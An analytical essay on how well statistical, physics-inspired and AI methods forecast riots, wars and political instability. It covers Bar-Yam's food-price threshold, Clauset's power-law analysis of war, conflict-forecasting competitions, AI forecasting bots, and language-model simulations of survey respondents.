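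Their test of the Arab Spring is more careful. They treat all the uprisings as one event and find a probability of just under 6% that it would coincide with such high prices by chance, because prices had been that high in about 15 of the 257 months since January 1990. They add that the probability would be much lower if each country counted separately, but the countries should not, because Egyptians had watched the Tunisians succeed.

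### The warning of 13 December 2010

Bar-Yam is often said to have predicted the Arab Spring. Lagi and colleagues say that on 13 December 2010 they sent the US government a report warning that food prices could cause unrest and political instability. Four days later, the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire.

The evidence for this warning is the researchers' own account. Their article lists a technical report by Lagi and Bar-Yam on the social and economic impact of the financial crisis, but their press release does not reproduce it. The claim is believable, since research offices of the US Air Force and Navy helped fund the work. But a general warning about food prices is much weaker than a prediction of the Arab Spring, and nothing in their description suggests that the report named Tunisia or gave a date.

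Vice's *Scientist Who Predicted Arab Spring* exaggerates the prediction. Its introduction says Bar-Yam predicted "exactly" that a wave of protests would unfold in the Middle East, but in the interview that follows, he claims only to have warned of "the possibility of food riots and political instability". The threshold of 210 was published only in 2011, in an article that used the Arab Spring to support it, so its match with the Arab Spring is a fit rather than a prediction.

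### Bread prices in Tunisia

The food-price mechanism has a problem in Tunisia, where the uprisings began. Cincotta (2014), in *High Food Prices an Unlikely Cause*, points out that the Tunisian government controlled food prices, and that the country's consumer food price index fell slightly between November and December 2010. A World Bank report estimated that about 5% of a change in the FAO index reached consumers within six months in Tunisia, compared with 33% in Egypt. At those rates, a 30% rise in world prices would have made food about 1.5% more expensive in Tunisia and 10% more expensive in Egypt. The Tunisian government announced cuts in the price of basic foods during the protests, but nobody responded.

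Lagi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that some countries had controlled food prices, but that unrest could spread through the region even if only a few failed to do so. That could explain the revolt in Egypt, but Tunisia revolted first, and it was among the countries that had controlled prices best.

Economists have found better evidence for the weaker claim that higher food prices increase unrest. Marc Bellemare's *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest* (2015) used monthly worldwide data from 1990 to 2011. Unrest can also raise food prices, for example by disrupting harvests, so Bellemare looked at price changes linked to natural disasters. He found that higher prices increased unrest but price volatility did not. An International Monetary Fund study that Cincotta cites found that the danger was greatest in the fast-growing cities of poor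 countries that import their food.

Bellemare's result makes it likely that expensive food contributes to unrest, but it doesn't show that 210 is a threshold. His study shares some of the threshold study's weaknesses, because it covers the same two price peaks and measures unrest through news stories. Its main advantage is that he didn't need to choose a cut-off.

### The forecast for 2012 and 2013

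The 2011 article also made a testable forecast. Lagi and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the rise in prices since 2004, leaving out the peaks, and extended it forward. The curve crossed the threshold in July 2012. With prices corrected for inflation, it crossed in April 2013 according to the text and August 2013 according to a caption. They expected unrest to persist and spread after the crossing.

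The annual averages below come from FAO's *World food prices stay high, but steady*, except for 2008 and 2014. The 2008 average comes from the World Economic Forum's *How have food prices changed over the last 15 years?* (2015), and the 2014 average comes from Dawn's *FAO food price index drops in December*.

| Year | Average index (2002–2004 = 100) | Distance from the threshold of 210 |
|---|---|---|
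| 2008 | 201.4 | 8.6 below |
| 2009 | 160.6 | 49.4 below |
| 2010 | 188.0 | 22.0 below |
| 2011 | 230.1 | 20.1 above |
| 2012 | 213.4 | 3.4 above |
| 2013 | 209.9 | 0.1 below |
| 2014 | 202 | 8 below |

The index did rise above 210 in July 2012, when the uncorrected curve crossed the threshold. But the immediate cause was a drought in the United States, which no one could have predicted from the curve. KCUR's *Can Riots Be Predicted?* (2012) reports that the group expected prices to reach the danger zone by early 2013 even without the drought. The underlying trend did not keep rising as forecast. Prices fell, and by December 2014 the index was down to 188.6.

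The forecast of unrest is harder to score, because the group had not said how many riots it expected or where. In October 2012, Bar-Yam told NPR that the predicted unrest was already happening. The protests then under way in the Middle East had begun over an anti-Islamic film. In *South African Riots*, Bar-Yam, Lagi and Bar-Yam (2013) also cited protests in Haiti and Argentina and the strikes at South African platinum mines, where police killed 34 strikers at Marikana in August 2012.

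South Africa is the strongest of these cases. Maize is the staple food there, its world price had just reached a record, and the miners were demanding large pay rises to cover basic necessities. But South African bread and cereal prices had risen with world prices and not come down afterwards. Food had been expensive for years, so its price is a poor explanation for why the violence came in August 2012. The evidence for Argentina is weaker still. Of the two news reports that Bar-Yam and colleagues cite, one is about the riots that brought down an Argentine president in December 2001, and the other reports two deaths during supermarket looting in 2012.

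By January 2013 the group had also refined the theory. They now expected widespread violence when prices were well above the threshold, but thought the outcome would depend on local conditions when prices were close to it. This is a sensible view of how riots start, but it made the theory consistent with almost any amount of unrest in 2012 and 2013. Food prices were higher on average in 2013 than in 2008, yet there is no record of a wave of food riots in 2013 on the scale of 2008. The largest protests of 2013 included those in Turkey over a park and in Brazil over bus fares.

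### A revised index and the record of 2022

A value of 210 on the FAO food price index no longer means what it did in 2011, because the FAO revised the index in July 2020. Cluff and Mustafa (2020) explain in *Revisions to the FAO Food Price Indices* that the FAO set the average of 2014 to 2016 at 100, updated the weights and increased the number of prices from 73 to 95. The old index averaged about 176 in those three years, so the old threshold is roughly 120 on the new scale. The conversion is approximate because the new index has grown a little more slowly. Cluff and Mustafa also stress that the index does not measure what shoppers pay, which was the difficulty in Tunisia.

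Food prices reached a record in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. The index stood at 160.3 (FAO, 2026), about a third above the converted threshold. Bar-Yam told Vice that the world was in a "regime of risk". He added that the pandemic had almost certainly moved the threshold, but that his group would have to analyse whether it had gone up or down. Without that analysis, the threshold could not be used to make a forecast.

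After food prices reached a record, unrest broke out in some countries, but there was no new Arab Spring. In Sri Lanka, protesters drove out the president in July 2022, after the government had run out of foreign currency to import fuel, food and medicine. Iran had protests over bread prices in May, but a much larger revolt in September began over the death of a young woman whom police had arrested for breaking the dress code. Egypt was the world's largest wheat importer and bought most of its wheat from Russia and Ukraine, so it should have been among the most exposed, but it kept its bread subsidies and had no uprising.

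Inflation makes the threshold even more ambiguous. In their South African article, Bar-Yam and colleagues drew one threshold fixed in current prices and another that rises with inflation, because the wages of the poor may or may not keep up. If the second threshold had risen with American consumer prices since 2011, it would have been about 153 in March 2022, slightly below the record, and would be above 168 today. The index was at 132.0 in November 2026, according to FAO. That is 10% above the fixed threshold but more than 20% below the rising one, and the theory does not settle which one applies.

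### Richardson's wars

Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, is best known for inventing the method behind modern weather forecasts. He also spent years listing what he called "deadly quarrels", from single murders to world wars, and sorting them by the number of people killed. The larger the quarrels, the fewer there were, and the decline was surprisingly regular. For wars, it approximately follows a power law:

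P(X ≥ x) ∝ x^(−α)

The left side is the probability that a war kills at least x people, and α determines how quickly that probability falls as x grows. With an α of 2, wars ten times as deadly would be a hundred times as rare. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports an estimate of 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07, by Clauset, a computer scientist. That number describes the density of wars at each size, which has an exponent one higher than the formula above, so α is about 0.53. Wars ten times as deadly are then only about three times as rare. (Turchin found a similar pattern in deaths from American political violence.)

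In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset finds that the law holds only for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Smaller wars deviate slightly from it, perhaps because different processes produce them.

With such a small α, one war can kill more people than all the others combined. Suppose α is 0.5 and every war kills at least 10,000 people. In a record of N wars, the largest will typically kill about 10,000 × N² people, the second largest a quarter as many, the third largest a ninth, and so on. The table shows sums of these typical sizes.

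| Wars in the record | Deaths in the largest | Deaths in all the others | Average per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 0.55 million | 155,000 |
| 30 | 9 million | 5.5 million | 484,000 |
| 100 | 100 million | 63 million | 1.6 million |

In each record, the largest war kills more people than all the others combined. If α were 2, the largest of 100 wars would account for only about 5% of the deaths.

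The average also keeps growing as the record gets longer, because a longer record is more likely to include a gigantic war. Someone who had seen only ten wars would underestimate the average of the next hundred by a factor of ten. When α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. It must stop holding at some size, since it predicts that a record of 1,000 wars would typically include one with ten billion deaths, more than the world's population. But nobody knows what that size is, and an average from a few quiet decades is of very little use for estimating the risk.

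The formula also makes the Second World War less of an anomaly than it seems. The war killed about 16.6 million soldiers in the dataset Clauset uses. With an α of 0.53, a war that passes 7,061 deaths has a 1.6% chance of becoming that large, or about one in 60. The dataset covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and roughly half of them passed 7,061 deaths, so we would expect about one war of that size.

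### Is the long peace a trend?

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, and many scholars agree with Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that war has declined. *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested whether this long peace could be due to chance.

Clauset classed the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars as large. There were 19 of them between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. This drop could be due to chance. If large wars had come at random at the same average rate throughout, we would expect about 8.5 in the later period, with about a 15% chance of five or fewer. Clauset compared the real record with simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and also found that the long peace was not unusual. He estimated that it would have to last another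 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance.

The peace may still be real, because a test based on 24 large wars can detect only an enormous change. In his 2019 article, Clauset says that the small sample probably partly explains the long wait. He also suggests that opposing trends may have cancelled out, with some causes of war weakening while others grew stronger. Someone who believes that nuclear weapons or trade have made a world war less likely can therefore accept Clauset's result without changing their mind very much.

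Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) reached a different conclusion from the same kind of data in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*. They looked for a point at which the whole distribution of battle deaths changed, instead of concentrating on the largest wars, which gave their method more power to detect a change. They found evidence that wars tended to be smaller after a change that most likely came around 1950. But a fall in the size of typical wars is only indirect evidence on the most important question, whether another world war has become less likely.

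The evidence seems to favour a modest decline in the size of typical wars, but it provides hardly any statistical information about the largest ones. Neither dataset includes the war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Military deaths in that war far exceed the roughly 27,000 deaths that Clauset's study used as the threshold for a large war, which slightly weakens the case that the long peace is a trend.

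### The timing of insurgent attacks

The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues have tried to predict when attacks will happen during a war. In *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), they studied the days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers in each province. They describe the gaps between these days with the formula

τₙ = τ₁ · n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the gap between the first two fatal days, τₙ is the nth gap, and b is the rate of escalation. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days and the 25th is 20 days. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Insurgents and soldiers both keep adapting, and if the insurgents adapt faster, attacks become more frequent.

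Johnson's group also found that b tended to rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of a province's first gap, τ₁. This lets them estimate b from τ₁, and so use a province's first two fatal days to predict all the later ones. To test the method on a province, they fitted the relationship using only the other provinces, which makes this a hold-out test rather than a dated forecast.

The test probably makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to produce a curve, so the method was tested only where the violence had continued, whereas an officer who has seen two attacks does not know whether there will be a third. Second, part of the link between b and τ₁ may be arithmetic. If a province's first gap is unusually long by chance, later gaps will tend to be shorter, which will look like rapid escalation in the formula. The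 natural baseline would be a forecast that each gap will be about as long as the last few.

Small errors in b also produce large errors in the predicted gaps. If the first gap is 100 days, the 25th would be 20 days with a b of 0.5 but under eight days with a b of 0.8.

Clauset and the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch found a similar acceleration in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009). The median delay between a group's first and second attacks was 433 days, and later delays were much shorter. But attacks did not become deadlier as groups gained experience. The number of attacks an experienced group will carry out therefore seems more predictable than the number of people each attack will kill.

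Johnson's group later used the Red Queen approach to forecast when malicious uses of AI online would start happening every day. *Controlling Bad-Actor-AI Activity at Scale across Online Battlefields*, published in January 2024, predicted that this would happen by mid-2024. In a loose sense it surely did, since people were misusing AI somewhere every day by then. But this may already have been true when the paper was published, and the category is so broad that it's hard to see how the forecast could have failed.

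### Forecasting rates and forecasting wars

A power law can give a useful forecast of how often wars of each size will happen. Wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths have begun about once every four years since 1823, and with an α of 0.53, about 7% of them should kill a million soldiers or more. That implies one such war about every 50 years, and about a one-in-six chance of at least one starting in any decade. A government could use these odds to decide how much to spend on preventing wars, just as engineers use the frequency of earthquakes to set building codes without knowing when the next one will strike.

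The odds are much less certain for wars larger than any on record. The chance that a war above the minimum kills 100 million soldiers ranges from about 0.3% to 1.2% when α varies by one standard error in either direction. The estimates also assume that the future will resemble the last two centuries, and Clauset and his critics disagree about whether it will.

The formula is almost useless for a particular war, because it gives every war that passes 7,061 deaths the same 1.6% chance of growing as large as the Second World War, whoever is fighting. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, a conflict can become large by being severe from the start, lasting a long time, or escalating. The last two depend on what happens after the war begins. To say more about a particular country, forecasters need information about it, such as its recent history of violence, and statistical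 conflict forecasting starts from this kind of information.

Bar-Yam's group could have used the food-price theory to forecast riot rates by publishing how many riots they expected each month at each level of the index, along with rules for counting them. The index has been near or above the threshold for much of the time since 2012, so there would now be years of monthly forecasts to score.

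## How other forecasting methods do on the same kinds of crisis

Political scientists forecast civil wars, coups and collapsing governments with statistical models based on what is known about each country. One of the best models flagged 18 of 21 outbreaks of instability, but it gave about 13 false alarms for every correct warning. In the first large competition for forecasting changes in violence, most entries did worse than a forecast of no change. Professional forecasters and AI systems do well on questions that are settled within months. These methods don't set a high standard, but nobody seems to have tested a physics-inspired model of unrest against them.

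### Four facts about a country

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the Central Intelligence Agency. Its lead author, Jack Goldstone, also devised the Political Stress Indicator, but the model does not use it. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. These included civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, and "adverse regime changes", such as the fall of a democracy or the collapse of a state.

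An episode began in only 1.9% of country-years (one country in one year), so the researchers used a method from the study of rare diseases. For each of the 117 episodes with usable data, they randomly chose three countries in the same region that had stayed stable. For example, if an African country became unstable in 1969, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three African countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971. This matching kept the model from relying simply on differences in risk between regions and periods.

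They tried a large number of variables and kept four:

- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- infant mortality, compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the government discriminated against a minority

Regime type mattered most. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy with factionalism, in which polarised blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all. Its odds of instability were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy with the same values for the other three variables. The political scientist James Vreeland had objected that the factionalism rating partly reflects low-level violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues answered by adding direct measures of protest and violence to the model, and the effect of regime type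 hardly changed.

The model correctly classified about 80% of the outbreaks and 82% of the stable cases two years ahead. Neural networks did not do substantially better. A quarter of the cases in the matched sample were outbreaks, so about 60% of the model's warnings in that sample would be correct. Outbreaks are much rarer in the real world, so a far smaller share of warnings is correct there, as with the hypothetical monthly alarm described earlier.

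Goldstone and colleagues tested their model on the years 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the model from earlier data and ranked every eligible country by its risk two years ahead. In the table, a ranking in the top fifth counts as a warning.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

Only 18 of the 251 warnings, or 7%, were correct. That is still about four times the base rate of 1.7%, and the risk without a warning was 0.3%. Forecasting 7% for countries with a warning and 0.3% for the rest would have given a Brier score about 5% better than forecasting 1.7% for every country. The warnings are useful to a foreign ministry deciding which embassies should update their evacuation plans, but they would be a poor reason to impose sanctions or send troops.

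The test also slightly favours the model, because the researchers chose its four variables using data up to 2003, and an analyst in 1994 would not have known which four to pick. *The Future is a Moving Target* (2024) reassessed the model and found that its accuracy varied a lot over time, peaked in the decade of the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab Spring, which toppled several long-lived autocracies, was only part of the reason. If the causes of instability change from decade to decade, that is also a problem for structural-demographic theory, which uses the same few causes to explain instability in ancient Rome and modern America.

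The model's other results give that theory mixed support. Urbanization, public debt and demography all contribute to the Political Stress Indicator, but Goldstone and colleagues found that none of the measures of them they tried was significant once the four variables were in the model. The strongest predictor was hostility between rival political elites, which fits the theory's focus on conflict among elites. The researchers did not test the theory's most distinctive measures, the relative wage and the number of people competing for elite positions.

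### Naming countries in advance

The Task Force also sponsored *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014), which predicted where leaders would lose or gain power outside the normal rules, through a coup, revolt or assassination, between April and September 2014. It combined several models, each built around one theme, such as protest or the leader's background. Each model estimated whether a country was at risk at all and, separately, when the leader of an at-risk country was likely to fall.

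The forecast, delivered on 8 May 2014, listed Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand among the countries at highest risk of an irregular change of leader. Two weeks later the Thai army seized power. In Yemen, Houthi rebels captured the capital in September, but the president did not resign until January, after the forecast period had ended. The other three countries had no irregular change of leader during that period.

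Forty-five such changes had occurred worldwide in the previous 13 years, or fewer than two in an average half-year, so five countries picked at random would probably have included none. But Thailand had been in the news for months because of mass protests, and its constitutional court had removed the prime minister the day before the forecast was delivered. The forecast is good evidence that the method beats chance, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-informed newspaper reader, who might have made a similar list.

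### Forecasting deaths month by month

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, or VIEWS, is a larger and more continuous effort. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) use it to publish monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict, up to three years ahead. They have also run two competitions in which outside teams try to do better.

*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes the first competition, in which 15 teams forecast how violence in Africa would change in each month from October 2020 to March 2021. Some made forecasts for whole countries and others for squares about 55 km wide. One of the main scores combined the size of the error with a penalty for getting the direction wrong. On that score, all nine country-level models did worse than a forecast of no change, while a few of the models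 for squares did better. Averaging all the entries gave a forecast that was better than the typical entry but not better than the best ones.

The defeat is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks, because scores based on absolute error favour forecasts of the most common outcome. Suppose there is a 30% chance that monthly deaths in a country will rise by 100 and a 70% chance that they will not change. The table shows the average score for three forecasts, where lower is better.

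| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| No change | 30 |
| A rise of 30, the true average | 42 |
| A 30% chance of a rise of 100, otherwise no change | 21 |

The first two scores are absolute errors. The third is the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. A forecaster who knows the true odds therefore loses to a forecast of "no change" when limited to a single number, but easily beats it when allowed to give probabilities. The first competition also covered only six months, so a handful of events dominated the results. The largest was the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which caused more than 1,300 deaths in one month.

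For the second competition, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the organisers changed the rules and asked teams to forecast the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025 as a set of possible values, from which the organisers could work out probabilities. Thirteen teams sent in 24 models by 23 June 2024, a week before the forecast period began. Few forecasts of social crises have been so well protected against hindsight, because the organisers announced the scoring measures in advance and published descriptions of the models before the outcomes were known. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one entry, lists three measures: the ranked probability score, a score based on how much probability a model gave to what actually happened, and a score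 that rewards narrow ranges containing the outcome.

PRIO's practical reason for the change is that an average alone would hide a small chance of many deaths. An aid agency may plan differently if it knows that about 10 deaths are likely next month but that there is a small chance of 1,000.

### Why outbreaks are the hard part

Models of armed conflict are much better at predicting that a war will continue than that one will start. Hegre and colleagues report that even sophisticated models usually fail to predict outbreaks of violence in places that have been peaceful. The best predictor of next month's deaths is last month's deaths, and a peaceful country has none. There are also few precedents to train models on, since 87% of the country-months in their data, and 99% of the monthly figures for small map squares, are zeros. Some competitors accepted this limit. One entry estimated the range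 of next month's deaths from the country's own recent death counts, a method that is easy to understand but cannot predict a change of trend.

*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports conflict deaths in 77 countries for the year from August 2024. The totals were highest in Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Russia and Mexico. Anyone who had looked at the previous year's figures could have named all of these except Russia, which had 10,243 deaths. Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024, in the first week of the period, and a forecast based on earlier deaths on Russian soil would have missed what followed. Predicting that sort of change would be far more useful than predicting that the war in Sudan would continue.

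In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh (2022) used a computer to sort more than four million newspaper articles by topic. They found that changes in the topics covered gave some warning of conflict, even in countries without recent violence. Their approach did well in the first VIEWS competition. But because outbreaks of conflict are rare, most countries with worrying news will stay at peace.

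Several newer models have been tested against the published VIEWS forecasts. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* holds back data from the 12 months to July 2025 for the comparison. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) looks for recurring shapes in the way deaths rise and fall across space and time, similar to Sornette's search for a particular curve in prices. It forecasts four half-year periods in 2022 and 2023 for Africa and the Middle East. VIEWS made its forecasts before the events happened, but the designers of the newer models could already know the outcomes. VIEWS was also tuned for forecasts up to 36 months ahead, not six, as *The geometry of conflict* acknowledges. Beating VIEWS in such a test would be a reason to enter a model in a live competition, but should count for less than winning one.

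### Social scientists against simple trends

People who know a subject well do not necessarily forecast it better. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Igor Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecasting tournament on American society that began in May 2020. In the first round, 86 teams of researchers received about three years of monthly data on political preferences, polarisation, life satisfaction, moods on social media, and racial and gender bias, and forecast the next 12 months. Six months later, 120 teams took part in a second round with updated data.

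On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical average, a straight-line trend or a forecast of no change. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, came from several disciplines, relied on past data and used simpler models.

The tournament was not about crises, and it started during a pandemic, when people's moods were hard to forecast. But several of the series were of the kind that opinion dynamics models are meant to explain. If specialists with three years of data can't reliably forecast political polarisation over 12 months more accurately than a straight line, there is good reason to doubt a modeller who predicts a sudden swing in opinion from assumed parameter values.

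### Professionals and AI systems

The people with the best forecasting records are mostly generalists who have been accurate on hundreds of questions. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters of this kind with teams of AI bots. The bots typically search the news, ask one or more language models for a probability several times, and combine the answers. In the spring 2026 contest, the professionals and the bots had 99 questions in common, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

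The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Were the professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
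| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 61% rather than 50%, and a gap of 0.3 points is roughly the difference between 50.1% and 50%. The result in the summer of 2026 was a statistical tie. Two equally good teams would have had a gap at least that large by chance about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the tie holds only for the best bots.

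Other comparisons also suggest that AI models now forecast about as well as the best people. In October 2025, the best AI model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 the two were probably about level, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. On 20 August 2026, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both bots and people.

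Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems are as good as superforecasters. The company has not found them to be as good in its work for clients, although it admits that its sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and de Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so neither is a neutral judge. Wilson's results seem the best evidence, because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

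Only some of these questions concern crises. Two examples Metaculus gives as typical are how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has begun work more relevant to crises. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents experts' forecasts of political events alongside those of the Metaculus community and three AI companies, but the experts forecast only six of the events.

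Metaculus instructs its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is also why a forecast of "no change" is so hard to beat. The advice is good for most questions but fails in a crisis, so a forecaster could do very well in these contests without being able to predict a revolution.

### Months, years and decades

All the questions in the spring 2026 contest resolved between January and May of that year, while Turchin's forecasts looked eight to ten years ahead. A forecaster's record on such short-term questions is therefore weak evidence of how well they can forecast that far ahead. Good Judgment makes the same point about Metaculus, whose questions it calls short-term by definition.

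How quickly accuracy falls as forecasts extend further ahead depends on the data they use. *The geometry of conflict* uses recent changes in the number of deaths, and describes 12 months as probably beyond the limit of reliable prediction. The Task Force model uses features that change slowly, such as regime type and infant mortality. With data from four years before the event instead of two, its accuracy in the matched samples fell only from just over 80% to 75%. That is encouraging for forecasting a decade ahead from structural conditions, but at the base rate of 1.7%, only about 5% of warnings would be correct from a model that was right about 75% of both outbreaks and stable cases.

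Goldstone and colleagues also estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth of risk would become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Some of the false alarms in the two-year test may therefore have been countries that became unstable later. But the samples behind these estimates overrepresented unstable countries, so the real proportions are probably lower.

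Few studies have tested long-range forecasts directly, because researchers have to wait so long for the results. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which countries' borders would change. A bomb programme takes years of visible preparation, whereas a state can break up quickly, and revolts seem more like break-ups in this respect.

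### Has the data-driven approach failed?

Turchin and Hoyer write that "theory-free big data approaches" have been unsuccessful at predicting rebellions and civil wars, and that structural-demographic theory has shown better promise. They are partly right, since data-driven models still predict outbreaks in peaceful countries poorly, and most entries in the first VIEWS competition scored worse than a forecast of no change.

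However, "unsuccessful" is too strong a verdict on the whole approach. For 18 of 21 outbreaks, the Task Force model ranked the country in its top fifth for risk. That model barely fits Turchin and Hoyer's description of theory-free big data, since it used only four variables, chosen from candidates that the researchers drew from theories of conflict. But the models that fit the description better have not done especially badly either. PRIO's summary of the first competition judged that complex models with hundreds of parameters were perhaps the best individual tools available for predicting conflict deaths.

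Turchin and Hoyer also hold the two approaches to different standards. We know how often the Task Force model was wrong because its developers counted its false alarms. We have no comparable figure for the roughly 20 past societies that Turchin and Hoyer cite, because the list consists mostly of crises. They could borrow the Task Force's design by matching each crisis with three societies from the same region and period that stayed calm. They would then compute the stress index for all four and see how often the society that broke down had the highest reading. By chance, that would happen a quarter of the time.

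No one seems to have compared the accuracy of the Political Stress Indicator, Bar-Yam's food-price threshold or an opinion-dynamics model of unrest with that of the Task Force model, VIEWS or a team of professional forecasters on the same cases. There are closer comparisons in economics, but the one for the simulation of Austria mostly covered ordinary growth, and the one for the forecast of the British lockdown slump covered a single quarter.

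The difficulty is partly practical. The stress index does not give probabilities, and most countries lack the decades of data it needs, whereas VIEWS requires a number for every country every month. Goldstone and colleagues tested other researchers' variables by adding them to their model and checking whether it improved. Researchers could narrow the gap by doing the same with the growth of the stress index over the previous 20 years, for the countries with enough data. If the forecasts did not improve, the index would add nothing to what governments could learn about the next few years from the model's four simpler variables.

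## Simulating societies with language models

Galam had to guess how an evenly split group of friends would settle an argument, because nobody had measured it. Since 2023, researchers have tried to avoid such guesses by using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to simulate people. *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* (Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) describes this as the latest revival of an old hope for a science of society with laws like those of nature. The models match survey answers fairly well and predict the results of many experiments. In the cleanest election test they did worse than polls, and there is almost no evidence on whether they can forecast a crisis.

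### From rules to prompts

In older agent-based models, the programmer writes a rule for each agent, such as "adopt the majority view of your group". In the newer kind, a language model replaces the rule, and each agent's turn runs as follows:

1. The program gives the language model a profile of the agent, such as a 54-year-old nurse in Ohio who usually votes Republican.
2. It adds the agent's relevant memories, which are records of what the agent has seen, said and done.
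3. It describes the situation, for example a news report or a message from a neighbour.
4. The language model writes what the agent says or does.
5. The program stores the response and shows it to other agents, who may react to it on their next turn.

*Generative Agents* (2023) introduced the approach with 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Over two simulated days, the share of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%, although nobody had written a rule for making friends. Later simulations are much larger. *SocioVerse* (2025) draws its agents from a pool of 10 million real users, and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) mentions a simulation of universal basic income with more than 10,000 agents.

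The main advantage is that these agents can respond to anything a researcher can put into words. Galam's model cannot represent a currency collapse or a police killing in the middle of a debate, but a language model can describe how a nurse in Ohio might react to either. This could matter a lot for crises, which often start with an event that no modeller thought to include.

The disadvantage is that a language model's assumptions are harder to find. A critic of Galam's model can see the number that decides ties, change it and recalculate. A language model has similar tendencies, but they are spread over billions of parameters, and nobody chose them to represent voters.

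### Matching survey answers

The best-known test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers built one agent from each transcript. The participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, twice, two weeks apart. In the original version of the study, the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own earlier answers.

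Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added several useful comparisons.

| Method | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
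| Smaller language model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

These figures make the original 85% less impressive. Predicting the most common answer for every participant would score about 75% by the same measure (59.3 / 79.5). The interviews add information, and agents with both interview and survey data get about two-thirds of the way from this baseline to participants' own consistency. But agents given only age, sex, race and party are hardly better than the baseline, and many large simulations use agents of that kind.

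The decision trees, a standard statistical method, did about as well as the best of the Claude agents, but the trees needed other people's answers to the question they were predicting. The agents didn't need those answers, so they are more useful for questions that no one has asked yet.

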